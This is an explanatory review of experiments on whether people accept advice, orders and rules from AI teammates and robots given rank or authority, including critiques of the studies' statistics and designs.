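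### Thirty-one people or 8,195 decisions

As reported, the regression treats the 8,195 decisions as independent evidence of how people respond to rank. But they came from only 31 people, and decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. If one participant likes the one-star teammate and keeps accepting its advice, the regression counts each acceptance as separate evidence that people in general prefer subordinates, even though they all reflect one person's preference.

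There is a standard way to estimate how much this matters. If each person makes *m* decisions in each condition and the correlation between those decisions is *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

In the aircraft game, *m* was about 88 (8,195 decisions divided among 31 people and three ranks). Everyone worked with every rank, so a person's general readiness to click cancels out, and *ρ* covers only the extra similarity among the decisions that one person makes with one rank. The paper does not report *ρ*. The table shows how different values of *ρ* would change the comparison between one-star and three-star teammates, for which the original test statistic was about 4.6.

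| Assumed correlation | Growth in standard error | Test statistic | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.6 | < .001 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 times | 3.3 | < .001 |
| 0.05 | 2.3 times | 2.0 | .05 |
| 0.10 | 3.1 times | 1.5 | .14 |

If the correlation is 0.05, the finding is right on the conventional border of significance, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.0, meaning no effect, to about 2.4. Even this small correlation corresponds to people's acceptance rates for a given rank varying by about nine percentage points around what their general habits would predict. That much variation would not be surprising, since one participant might work with both one-star teammates near the end, when they know the game well, while another works with them near the start. Varying the order prevents this from favouring one rank on average, but the order still affects each person's results.

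The true correlation could differ from 0.05. If it were 0.01, the result would be comfortably significant. Anyone with the logs could easily resolve this by calculating the difference between one-star and three-star acceptance for each participant and testing those 31 differences. A regression that lets the effect of rank vary by participant would do the same with more precision.

### Whether the stars meant rank

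Even if the difference in acceptance is real, something other than rank may have caused it, because the manipulation check failed. The leader-or-follower ratings hardly differed between ranks (*p* = .921), and Gall and Stanton urge caution about every finding that involves rank.

They reply that they asked the question at the wrong time. Participants answered it after each mission, when they had just seen the teammate perform, so their answers may have reflected its performance rather than its category. The researchers recommend asking before each mission in future studies. The wording supports their explanation, since the question was whether the teammate had been a leader or a follower "in the missions". *The New Social Image* (2026) took a more direct approach by having people rate how far an AI at work seemed to be their superior, subordinate or teammate.

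Participants' written comments show that at least some of them noticed the stars, but not how many did. One explained why a low-rank teammate got a small share of the blame by writing, "I had to take the lead due to my ranking", and another "expected more from 3-star agents". Participants saw the teammate's picture, with its stars, before each mission and again beside the score at the end, but not during the 40 seconds when they made their decisions.

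Some participants who noticed the stars seem to have read them as a sign of skill rather than seniority. One trusted a teammate because it had a "3-star rating", as if the stars measured quality, like a hotel's. Another felt that three stars and human attributes went with "better judgement". If most participants read the stars this way, they accepted less advice from the teammate that seemed more skilled.

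The participants' comments make the result more puzzling. People who mentioned rank as a reason for trust mostly thought that more stars deserved more trust, but the clicks of the whole group went the other way. Gall and Stanton sorted the answers into those about a teammate's category, such as its stars or human appearance, and those about its predictability and dependability. When participants explained which teammate they trusted least, they gave reasons based on category only for low-rank teammates.

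Gall and Stanton suggest that participants first based their trust on the stars and later on performance. One participant "started trusting based on the ranking but evolved to trust based on the situation". Another initially put most trust in the three-star human-like teammate "based on stars", but found the one-star version more trustworthy as the game went on. This could explain why first impressions faded, but by itself it predicts that the ranks should end up equally trusted, because their advice was equally good. For the superior to end up less trusted, people must also have judged its mistakes more harshly than the same mistakes by a subordinate.

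Disappointed expectations would explain this result, and the complaint about expecting more from three-star agents is consistent with that explanation. Researchers could test it with the existing logs. In the first mission with a new teammate, people should accept recommendations more often from a three-star teammate than from a one-star teammate, and over the next three missions they should do so less often. If they already accepted the three-star teammate's recommendations less often in the first mission, before it had made any mistakes, disappointment with that particular teammate cannot be the reason.

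Differences between the faces may also explain the results. Each human-like rank had its own eyes and hair, so people may have preferred the one-star face for reasons unrelated to its star, as Gall and Stanton acknowledge. But these differences cannot fully explain the results for acceptance, because the machine-like pictures differed only in their stars and acceptance was still lower for the superior.

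The paper also offers power distance as an explanation. Participants averaged only 2.91 out of seven on the scale, and people who dislike unquestioning obedience may be less receptive to orders from above. In *Working with Agentic \`Teammates'*, one office worker said that some people "don't really like getting told what to do by an agent", and another used the word "babysat". But the teammate in the experiment never gave an order, and the regression did not include power distance as a predictor, so it offers no evidence that participants with lower scores were the ones who turned down the three-star teammate.

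### Blame after the missions

After each mission, participants saw the teammate's picture and the team's score, then rated how much they agreed that their partner was responsible for any errors and that their partner was to blame for most of the problems. Gall and Stanton took both items from the parts-depot experiment but used the wording "my partner" for every rank, so the wording cannot explain any differences between ranks.

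The table gives the average blame on a scale from one to seven, combining passenger and supply missions.

| Teammate | Missions | One star | Two stars | Three stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Easy | 2.70 | 2.70 | 3.02 |
| | Hard | 3.16 | 3.81 | 4.09 |
| Machine-like | Easy | 2.55 | 2.49 | 2.77 |
| | Hard | 3.90 | 3.53 | 3.61 |

Participants blamed the human-like superior more than the human-like subordinate, by 0.62 points over all missions (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 1.15) and by 0.92 points in hard missions. With machine-like teammates, rank made no significant difference. In hard missions, people also blamed the human-like subordinate 0.73 points less than the machine-like subordinate. Observers of human companies also blame a boss more than an employee, so Gall and Stanton see these results as support for the view that people apply social rules to machines that seem human.

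The blame result is statistically more robust than the acceptance result because the analysis compared each person's ratings across conditions, and so accounted for there being only 31 participants. The stars had also just reappeared on the screen when participants gave their ratings.

However, more than half of the overall gap between one and three stars comes from hard missions with passengers aboard. In those missions, the human-like subordinate received an average of 2.74, while the other eleven averages for hard missions lie between 3.19 and 4.13. Over the remaining missions, the gap averages less than 0.4. People may be especially reluctant to blame a subordinate when imaginary lives are lost, but one unusually low average among 24 could also be chance.

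The different faces are a more serious problem for the blame result than for the acceptance result. Blame rose with rank only among the human-like teammates, whose faces varied, and not among the machine-like ones, whose pictures were identical except for the stars. This pattern would be expected if rank matters only for human-like agents, but also if participants simply found the one-star man more likeable. Giving each face one star for some participants and three for others would have ruled out the second explanation.

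The paper's abstract also concludes that people accepted more of the blame themselves when the teammate was of low rank. The two items do not measure this, because they are only about the partner. A participant who excused the subordinate could equally have blamed themselves, the clock, the enemy fire or the difficulty of the mission. The remark about having to take the lead because of one's ranking suggests that at least one person did feel more responsible. An experimenter would have to ask people separately about their own responsibility to find out whether that was common.

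### Later work

No direct replication of the experiment seems to have appeared. By July 2026 the citation database Scopus listed only five citations of Gall and Stanton, and recent experiments on human-AI teams have mostly varied factors other than rank.

Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which a human leader directed one human and two AI subordinates as they moved blocks together. The researchers varied the agents' ability and integrity, but the agents always ranked below the leader. The experiment may help explain which AI subordinates people trust, but not whether people would trust the same AI less as a superior.

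Samotin (2026) ran a survey experiment comparing 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with a demographically similar group. Cadets know exactly what stars on a uniform mean and are trained to defer to people who have more of them, so they would be a much fairer test of the prediction that rank brings deference than the volunteers from Facebook were. But Samotin studied whether soldiers rely too much on algorithmic advice in general, not whether they would rely on it more if the algorithm outranked them.

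## Why a machine in charge may persuade less, or more

The three-star teammate in the aircraft game could neither add to a player's score nor reduce it, and nobody told the players how it had earned its stars. A cadet who meets a three-star general knows that the army has a procedure for promoting people and that the general can reward or punish the cadet. People who know neither of these things about a machine may see little reason to take its title seriously. Other researchers have therefore studied a machine's legitimacy and its real authority over rewards and penalties. Their experiments help explain why a robot in charge can persuade people less than a robot helper does, but more than a human colleague does.

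### From a title to a decision

Suppose a person taking an attention test counts five police stations, and the robot running the test then says it counted seven. The person mostly has to decide who counted better. But the robot's position also makes them consider whether a robot should be running the test at all, and what it can do to someone who ignores it.

A rough inequality keeps these considerations apart. The person has reason to switch to the robot's answer if

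(*q* − *p*)*M* + *R* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the robot is right, as the person sees it, *p* is the chance that their own answer is right, *M* is what a correct answer is worth to them, *R* is what they expect to gain by pleasing the robot (or to avoid losing), and *C* is how much they dislike giving way to it.

This rough sketch shows how one title can have opposite effects. If the person takes the title as a sign of skill, *q* rises. If the title comes with control over bonuses, *R* may rise. If the person thinks the robot has a right to its position, *C* falls and may even become negative, since people can feel good about doing their duty. If they think the robot is an upstart, *C* rises and may outweigh everything else.

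French and Raven's list of the sources of power, which Hou and colleagues drew on in their review of power in robotics, fits the inequality fairly well. Expert power works through *q*, and reward and coercive power work through *R*. Legitimate power lowers *C*, as does referent power, which comes from being someone others identify with. The review notes that social psychologists now mostly define power as control over outcomes that another person values, rather than as influence. By that definition, a robot that can dock someone's pay has power over them even if they ignore everything it says.

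Radkani, Qian and Saxe, in *Perceived legitimacy of authority influences rule endorsement and intent to comply*, treat a rule-setting authority's legitimacy as a matter of impartiality, competence and benevolence. In an interview for Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson named trust and shared identity as sources of legitimacy, and he finds shared identity missing between people and robots. People have to trust an authority enough to believe that it can achieve a common goal. A robot might therefore be impartial and competent and still not seem legitimate.

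### Pepper as experimenter and as helper

Saunderson and Nejat ran their experiment with 32 volunteers aged 18 to 41 and Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. For half of the volunteers, chosen at random, Pepper was the experimenter. When each volunteer knocked, Pepper called "please come in", and no one else was in the room. Saunderson, watching through a camera, saw most of these volunteers look around for a human and stay visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session in person and said that Pepper was there to help.

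The tasks tested attention and memory. In one, the volunteer listened to a string of directions, such as up, down, left and right, and then said where on a grid they had ended up. The volunteer gave a first answer, Pepper made a suggestion, and the volunteer gave a final answer. In *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, Hopkin plays a recording of a volunteer guessing row 6, column 1. Saunderson asks, "Pepper, what do you think?" and the robot replies that it thinks they are in row 7.

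Persuasion was the change between the two answers. For numerical answers, researchers often express such a change as a fraction:

(final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer).

Someone who counted five police stations, heard Pepper say seven and settled on six would score one half.

The researchers varied the money separately from the role. Each volunteer started with $10, which could grow or shrink with their performance, according to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*. University of Toronto Engineering explains that every volunteer did the set of three tasks twice, once with rewards for correct answers and once with penalties for wrong ones. Volunteers could therefore meet a helper that fined them or an experimenter that paid them. Cosmos instead describes a friendly Pepper that paid and an authoritative Pepper that fined.

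Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter, and more persuasive with rewards than with penalties. Popular Science reports that the helper was about 60 per cent persuasive with both men and women, while the experimenter persuaded about 45 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men. If the group had equal numbers of men and women, that is about 35 per cent overall. Cosmos adds that Pepper's suggestion was always right, so people who resisted it gave up correct answers. Making Pepper the boss led people to defer too little to good advice, which is a less obvious miscalibration than deferring too much.

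A difference of 25 percentage points is large, but 32 people is a small sample, especially for comparing men with women. If individual rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap between the roles, with 16 people in each, would be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence. The 20-point gap between men and women under the robot experimenter would rest on perhaps eight people of each sex and be only 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Saunderson found this gap the most surprising part of the study and connected it to a review of 70 studies in which men tended to be more defiant towards authority. He called his interpretation, that the men felt threatened, "a bit speculative".

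Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may have been averse to the authoritative robot because they did not accept it as a legitimate authority, saw its behaviour as dominant, or felt that it threatened their autonomy. All three would raise *C*, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Some volunteers called the authoritative Pepper "creepy" or "inhuman", which is consistent with any of the three explanations.

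The two roles also differed in ways that have little to do with rank. A human beside the helper asked for its opinion in front of the volunteer, which amounts to an endorsement from the person in charge. Nobody vouched for the experimenter. Volunteers may also have wondered why an examiner would offer hints on its own test, and some may have suspected a trick. A human examiner who offered hints would raise the same suspicion. The researchers contrast their result with what they expected from research on humans, but a fair comparison would need a human experimenter to sit alone with volunteers and read Pepper's lines.

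Novelty may also explain some of the resistance. Popular Science reports that most people in the authority group were following Pepper's hints by the end, and that everyone finished the study. They also came in, sat down and did the tasks when Pepper told them to, so volunteers could follow the robot's instructions about the procedure while doubting its advice about the answers.

### Why rewards worked better than penalties

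Saunderson and Nejat explain the effect of money with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. If volunteers saw Pepper's answer as safer than their own, they should have preferred it when they could win a reward and been more willing to risk their own answer when they faced a penalty.

Prospect theory is an incomplete explanation if every correct answer earned the same reward and every wrong one cost the same penalty. If a person's own answer is right with probability *p* and Pepper's with probability *q*, switching to Pepper's answer changes the expected payment by (*q* − *p*)*M*, whether *M* is the reward or the penalty. The answer more likely to be right is therefore the better choice in both cases. Under prospect theory, people distort amounts and probabilities, but they still prefer a higher chance of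 the same prize and a lower chance of the same loss. The theory could explain the difference if, for example, payment depended on how close an answer was, so that people were choosing between a moderate result and a gamble.

A simpler possibility is that people disliked a robot that fined them. Saunderson told Hopkin that volunteers seemed very uncomfortable with a robot that was in charge and used its authority "in a slightly negative way". *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) also cites an experiment by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with a robot's punishments and perhaps did not accept its authority to punish. A robot's power to punish, like its title, seems to influence people only if they see it as legitimate.

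The order of the tasks may also have mattered. In the university's account, the rewards came first. If that was so for everyone, volunteers had more practice, and perhaps more confidence in their own answers, by the time they faced the penalties. But they had also had more time to notice that Pepper was right, which should have made it more persuasive.

Pepper's control of money gave it only weak real authority. The money depended on whether the answer was correct, so people earned nothing just for agreeing with Pepper, and *R* in the inequality was close to zero. A manager who decides bonuses by personal judgement has much more power over people, because they can gain by agreeing even when they think the manager is wrong.

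### A robot leader beside a human without power

*Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?* (Hou, Lee and Jung, 2023) seems at first to contradict the result with Pepper. Each participant worked in a team with a human and a robot. According to the summary in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, participants were significantly more influenced by whichever teammate had authority.

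The paper's subtitle, "Robots in Power Can Have More Influence Than Humans on Decision-Making", refers to the finding that a robot with power had more influence than a human without it. This doesn't show that a robot leader has more influence than a human leader.

Both findings could be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot's influence in one role with its influence in another, while Hou, Lee and Jung compared a robot's influence with that of a person in the same room. Suppose that a robot helper moves people 60 per cent of the way towards its answers, a robot boss moves them 35 per cent, and a human colleague with no power moves them 20 per cent. The robot loses influence when it becomes the boss but still has more than the human.

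Rank may also serve a different purpose when there is another adviser. A volunteer alone with Pepper could fall back on their own answer, and keeping it was a small assertion of independence. A person who gets different advice from two teammates needs some way to choose between them, and can use rank to do so. Following the leader may not feel like surrender then, since the person would have to side with somebody anyway.

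The experiments may also differ in how legitimate the robot's authority seemed. When a robot leads a team that includes another human, people may seem to have agreed to the arrangement. The volunteers in the Pepper experiment, by contrast, opened a door and found a robot where they had expected a researcher. To test these explanations, an experiment could have a human researcher introduce every session, record people's own answers first, and vary separately whether the robot leads and whether a human colleague also gives advice.

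The third study in a Virginia Tech dissertation, *Effects of Human Emotions, Robot Reliability, and Team Hierarchy on Human-Robot Interaction*, had 52 participants and compared teams in which the human followed a robot leader with teams in which the human led and the robot followed. People in the follower role thought the robot was less responsive but complied with it more. They could do both because going along with the leader is part of a follower's job, whereas a human leader can turn down a robot's suggestion without breaking any such expectation. The study therefore shows that roles affect compliance, but gives less indication of whether people found the robot leader convincing.

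### Making the robot's power legitimate or illegitimate

The experiments described so far leave legitimacy as an explanation after the fact. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, varied it directly. They proposed that differences in legitimacy could explain why earlier experiments on robot leaders disagreed. They ran three preregistered experiments with 431 participants in total. (Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to go looking for a favourable result afterwards.)

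Participants worked online with a virtual robot on allocation decisions under uncertainty. They answered on a continuous scale, so they could move part of the way towards another party's view. Power included the leader's role and control over the final decision and bonuses, so a follower could gain by keeping the leader happy. A follower also loses less by deferring when the leader controls the final decision, because the follower's own answer then has less effect on the outcome. The term (*q* − *p*)*M* shrinks, and even a small hope of a bonus may be enough to make the follower defer.

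In the first and second experiments, Cao and colleagues varied whether a robot or a human held power, and whether that power was presented as legitimate, presented as illegitimate or left unexplained. They varied legitimacy through competence (whether the holder was good enough for the position) and procedural fairness (whether it had obtained the position fairly). People complied more with a robot whose power was legitimate than with one whose power was illegitimate.

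Varying how fairly a robot was selected is a cleaner test of whether its right to lead matters than varying its competence, provided that the selection procedure doesn't also select for skill. People who learn that a robot is competent have a good reason to follow it even if they care nothing about its right to lead, because its answers are more likely to be correct. In the inequality, competence raises *q* as well as lowering *C*. But if people follow a robot more after it wins its position in a fair draw than in a rigged one, the difference can hardly come from its expertise.

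The third experiment used a more realistic collaboration and gave participants no explicit cue about legitimacy, to see what they would assume on their own. They regarded a robot leader as less legitimate than a human leader and complied with it less. In a mediation analysis, the lower perceived legitimacy accounted for the reduced compliance.

By itself, this method has the same weakness as before. Someone who dislikes robots might rate the leader as illegitimate and also ignore it, without the rating causing them to ignore it. The first two experiments partly address this weakness because the researchers controlled people's reasons for accepting the power, and compliance changed accordingly. Together, the three experiments are better evidence that legitimacy affects compliance than any one alone.

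The sample is small once it is divided among the experiments and conditions. If participants were split evenly, each experiment had about 144 people. Two holders of power and three kinds of legitimacy make six combinations, so if each person saw only one, each combination had about 24 people. A comparison between two groups of 24 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Comparisons that pool several groups can detect smaller differences.

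Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their manipulation of legitimacy was relatively weak, which may be why some attitudes changed less than compliance did. They studied one kind of power, one kind of task and a simulated collaboration with a robot on a screen. Their results therefore apply best to workplaces with explicit leader and follower roles. People's opinion of the machine's right to lead may matter less where the law or a safety rule requires them to comply.

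The table sets out what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | Who held power | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunderson and Nejat | Robot experimenter | Same robot as helper | People changed their answers less |
| Hou, Lee and Jung | Robot or human teammate | The teammate without power | The teammate with power had more influence |
| Virginia Tech dissertation | Robot leader | Robot follower | People complied more |
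| Cao and colleagues, first two experiments | Robot with legitimate power | Robot with illegitimate power | People complied more |
| Cao and colleagues, third experiment | Robot leader | Human leader | People complied less |

All five comparisons are different, so the results do not directly contradict each other. The Pepper experiment and the dissertation come closest to conflicting, since both compared a robot in a high position with one in a lower position. But the dissertation also changed the human's job from leader to follower, whereas the volunteers in the Pepper experiment had the same job throughout and could keep their own answers.

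### The place people expect a robot to have

A robot leader starts with a disadvantage in legitimacy because most people expect robots to serve. Users may see a robot as a tool even when its designers call it a companion. *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of 28 people about a robot companion for the home. Respondents could pick more than one role for it, and 79 per cent wanted an assistant, 45 per cent a servant and fewer than 20 per cent a friend.

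Babel and colleagues studied whether this low status changes when a robot acts for a person. For example, if a robot is queuing for food because its owner is disabled and cannot come, people who push in front of it are in effect pushing in front of the owner. The researchers asked 86 participants about conflicts with machines, including delivery robots, cars with and without passengers, and telepresence robots, which let a distant person see and speak through them. Participants gave a robot more priority when the human it represented was visible.

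A machine can therefore gain status from its association with a person. Saunderson's introduction may have given Pepper the helper some status in this way, although it presented the robot as an assistant. Similarly, an employee might respond differently to a decision made by an AI system than to the same decision passed on by the system for a named manager. Babel and colleagues did not test that case, and giving a robot priority in a queue is different from taking its advice.

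People sometimes accept a robot's claim to priority when they know the reason for it. In a simulation that Babel and colleagues describe, people stepped aside for robots they believed to be on urgent tasks, even though this hurt their own performance. In other research, people were less willing to help a robot than a human even when the robot's task was more urgent. Urgency can evidently give people a reason to yield to a robot, but it does not always overcome the expectation that robots should wait.

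*Robot in Charge*, by Li, Ju and Nass, also provides some direct evidence that people hold robots to a different standard from humans. Participants watched videos of pairs in which one party was more dominant. When a robot dominated a human, viewers trusted both of them less than when the human dominated the robot. Viewers of two humans showed no such difference. The experiment with Pepper lacked this human comparison, but the viewers here were judging other people's relationships and had no advice to accept or refuse. Dominance is also a way of behaving, and a robot can hold a senior position without acting dominant.

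Children seem to have more detailed expectations about which robots should lead, and in what. For *Who's the Boss?*, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026) held a 75-minute design session with 17 children aged six to nine and asked when a robot should take control, share it or leave it to them. They presented the robots as teachers, classmates or mentees (learners whom the child would guide). The children granted teacher robots autonomy, but expected classmate robots to behave as peers and mentee robots to defer.

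Children did not let a robot control everything just because it had the role. They resisted most strongly in matters that adults normally regulate and in those tied to their own skill or self-expression, and were more willing to hand over control where they felt less competent. They also saw some appeal in a robot that could take an adult's place, since they considered robots less legitimate authorities than humans. A weak authority may be attractive because it is easier to overrule. If adults reason the same way, some employees might welcome a robot supervisor they don't intend to obey, and a survey showing that they accept it would be a misleading guide to how far they would follow it.

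The session included 17 children, so it can show which distinctions children make but not how common they are. The children were also describing what robots ought to do, so the findings concern expectations rather than behaviour. Experiments with adults usually give a machine one rank for the whole task, and the findings suggest examining different kinds of decisions separately. A person might accept an AI superior for scheduling but not for judging their writing, and an average over both would hide the difference.

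### Designing a robot to seem authoritative

If a title does not persuade people, a designer might try to make the robot look or act like an authority. Making it taller may not help, even though tall people tend to seem more commanding. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), people complied more with a robot 95 centimetres tall than with one 132 centimetres tall. The robot entered the room after participants believed the experiment was over and invited them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. They could refuse or answer as few questions as they liked.

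In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues wanted to give robots *authoritative presence*, an impression of authority that comes from the robot's own behaviour and needs no connection to a particular person or organisation. They point out that in most experiments on authority, the robot has authority because a human researcher introduces it as an experimenter or coach. One android gained authority by resembling a famous professor, but only with people who knew of the professor's achievements.

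Chang and colleagues got their ideas from the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden human operates a robot that participants believe to be autonomous. (The robot in the parts depot worked this way.) Operators have to keep the robot from seeming suspiciously clever or human. The team interviewed 11 researchers about how they do this, then designed a robot that did the opposite. It held open-ended conversations, took varying amounts of time to reply, moved at inconsistent speeds and seemed to know what people were doing without looking at them.

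In an online experiment, 942 people watched videos of a Pepper robot with or without these behaviours, and the researchers counted how many of its requests each person carried out. The behaviours increased compliance. But people who saw them rated the robot as having less authority, so the increase can't have come from seeing it as a greater authority.

Chang and colleagues had expected the behaviours to suggest that the robot was highly capable or that a human was behind it. Either impression could make people comply without believing that the robot had a right to command. Someone who suspects that a person is watching might comply out of politeness to that person, much as participants in the study by Babel and colleagues gave way to a robot when they could see whom it represented. People might also find an unpredictable robot mildly unsettling and do as it asks to end the encounter. The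 result therefore limits any theory that people comply only when they consider the authority legitimate. It is also a warning to designers, because people who obey software without being persuaded of its authority have little opportunity to judge whether they should.

A robot in a modest position is not necessarily safer. The helpful Pepper was more persuasive, which benefited the volunteers only because its answers were correct. James Young, a University of Manitoba computer scientist quoted in Cosmos, observed that banks and restaurants can already use social robots without oversight where money is at stake. A robot might sell more loans by posing as a customer's friend than as a financial authority.

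### AI leaders at work

Most of this evidence comes from physical robots, or from pictures and videos of them, but companies are more likely to give a leading role to software. Juenke, Petri and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?*, propose three experiments on whether employees comply with an AI leader, but they report no data. The first experiment would compare a human leader with an AI leader that communicates by text, and the second would repeat the comparison with avatars. They expect legitimacy and social presence, the sense of being with somebody, to explain part of any difference.

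The third experiment would use only AI leaders and vary whether the avatar looks experienced or inexperienced, and formal or casual. An experienced look could affect compliance because employees may infer that the AI has a better claim to lead, or because they may infer that it knows more. Giving all employees the same accurate information about the AI's past performance, whichever avatar they see, would make it easier to tell these two explanations apart.

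## Orders, rules and requests from a machine

People who turned down Pepper's answer or an AI teammate's route were only declining advice. Employees also receive orders, rules and requests, and they comply with many of them without asking whether they are wise. A cashier who thinks the refund procedure is silly usually follows it anyway. People might therefore follow a machine's orders even if it is bad at persuading them.

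Most experiments on whether people obey machines compare an AI or a robot with a human in the same position. They show how compliance with a machine differs from compliance with a human, but not whether a machine gets more compliance as a superior than as a peer. Even if people obey an AI supervisor less than a human supervisor, they might obey an AI colleague less still, and these experiments would not reveal that.

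### A pointless rule that costs $1.20

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) gave 977 Americans a rule that served no purpose and cost them money to obey. Each person saw 20 coins on a screen, worth ten cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and the person could press a Stop button at any moment to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign on the screen changed from a minus to a plus before pressing the button. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so anyone who obeyed lost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Participants knew that the sign would change but not when.

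Nobody punished those who broke the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Before starting, everyone had to correctly calculate their earnings for stopping at two different moments, so few people can have obeyed because they misunderstood the payments.

In the instructions, the researchers told 487 people that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the other 490 that it came from another American user of Prolific, the website where everyone had been recruited. Both statements had some basis. In a pilot, 28 per cent of 291 Prolific users said they would impose the rule, and ChatGPT chose to impose it in 45 of 100 separate chats.

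Suri and colleagues had predicted that people would obey the human more, but 64.3 per cent obeyed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9 per cent obeyed the human's. With this many people, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about six percentage points in either direction. This null result is therefore much more informative than the one in the parts depot, where reliance scores were already close to the top of the scale.

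To explain why anyone obeys such a rule, the researchers use a framework in which compliance depends on four things:

*C* = *f*(*R*, *I*, *S*, *P*),

where *R* is respect for rules as such, *I* is the material incentive, *S* is the pull of what other people do and approve of, and *P* is concern for those whom a violation would affect. In the coins task *I* is negative, because obedience costs money, and *P* drops out, because nobody else is affected. Only *R* and *S* remain.

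The researchers asked people what they would do if various shares of the other participants disapproved of breaking the rule. About 35 per cent of those under ChatGPT's rule, and 37 per cent of those under the human's, would obey however few disapproved. Many of the rest would obey if enough others disapproved of breaking it. When hardly anyone else disapproved, 44 per cent would obey either rule setter. When nearly everyone disapproved, 74 per cent would obey ChatGPT and 80 per cent the human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

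People can follow a rule because they respect rules or want to fit in, without believing that the rule setter is entitled to give orders. The human rule setter in this experiment was also just another user of the website, with no authority over anyone. The result therefore shows that a rule from ChatGPT works as well as a rule from a stranger, which is a weaker test than a comparison with a rule from a boss.

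Participants may have given no thought to who chose the rule and obeyed out of deference to the university researchers who put it in the instructions. Suri and colleagues report that about 58 per cent of people complied in earlier versions of the task in which the experimenter set the rule, and that compliance barely changed when the rule came from a political ally or an opponent. If the source of a rule makes so little difference, ChatGPT needs no authority of its own to get the usual rate of compliance. Employees might likewise follow safety rules drafted by an AI, since they would see them as their employer's rules.

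### Feeling close to the rule setter

Whether ChatGPT or a Prolific user set the rule made little difference to compliance, but compliance was related to how close participants felt to the rule setter. They rated this closeness by adjusting the overlap between two circles, one representing themselves and the other the rule setter. On the resulting scale from 1 to 11, ratings averaged 5.7 for the Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT.

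Suri and colleagues then split the people under each rule setter into a closer half and a more distant half. The table shows how many in each half said they would obey, depending on how many others disapproved of breaking the rule.

| Others who disapprove | ChatGPT, closer | ChatGPT, more distant | Human, closer | Human, more distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 51% | 37% | 50% | 38% |
| 41–60% | 70% | 51% | 73% | 59% |
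| 81–100% | 82% | 66% | 86% | 73% |

People who felt close to ChatGPT seem to have been more willing to obey at every level of disapproval. Compliance rises by about 30 points from the top row to the bottom, both for them and for people who felt distant. This differs slightly from the researchers' conclusion that people who feel closer respond more strongly to what others think.

Surprisingly, ChatGPT did no worse than the human even though people felt less close to it, probably because the expected difference is small. Each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points more compliance in these hypothetical questions, so a gap of 1.8 points in closeness should lower compliance with ChatGPT's rule by less than four percentage points. Compliance with its rule was in fact about three percentage points lower on these questions, and the difference disappeared once the analysis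 took closeness into account. But the difference was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that closeness affected compliance.

In the coins task itself, closeness made no significant difference. Among people given ChatGPT's rule, 67 per cent of the closer half obeyed it, compared with 62 per cent of the more distant half. The researchers also measured closeness after the task and did not try to change it. People who like following rules may just be more likely to report feeling close to others, in which case making an AI seem closer would not make anyone more obedient.

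### A coach that urges people to continue

Pressing a button late takes seconds and nobody is there to argue, but in other experiments a robot has urged people to continue a tedious task after they wanted to stop. In the best-known earlier study, by Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2016), a small humanoid robot acted as the experimenter and had people rename computer files by hand. Participants kept complying with its requests to continue even after indicating that they wanted to stop.

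*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) added the human comparison missing from the renaming experiment. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach told them how many they had got right. The coach was a human, a small humanoid robot (Nao), or a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner disguised with a printed shell and a camera. The coach was either beside the participant or on a live video link from the next room. When participants asked to stop practising, the coach urged them to continue, and did so again if they repeated the request.

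The prompts came from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks. Here the only downside of obeying was boredom. The coach had what Haring and colleagues call delegated authority, which a superior informally lends to a subordinate.

People complied with the robots for up to 11 minutes, but they complied more with the human. Whether the coach was in the room and how human it looked had only weak effects.

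The 11 minutes are a maximum, so most people presumably gave the robots less time. Some participants may also have kept going because they thought the advice was good. Earlier research had found that people need several hundred attempts to master the radar task, so participants unsure of their progress had a sensible reason to practise longer. Renaming files offers no such benefit, so it is a purer test of obedience.

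The first of the two studies analysed 60 people, ten for each combination of coach and location. With 20 people per coach, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so the true effect of human-likeness could be moderate even though the study found a weak one. The researchers also excluded seven of their 74 recruits for not finishing within the hour. If some of those seven ran out of time because they kept practising whenever the coach asked, the analysis left out some of the most obedient participants.

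The second study added a larger robot, Baxter, and drew its participants from a population with a strict chain of command. They too complied less with the robots than with the human. Evidently, people used to obeying superiors will not necessarily obey a machine that has been given authority as readily as they obey a person. But the robots were coaches outside any chain of command, so the study doesn't show how such people would treat a machine that formally outranked them.

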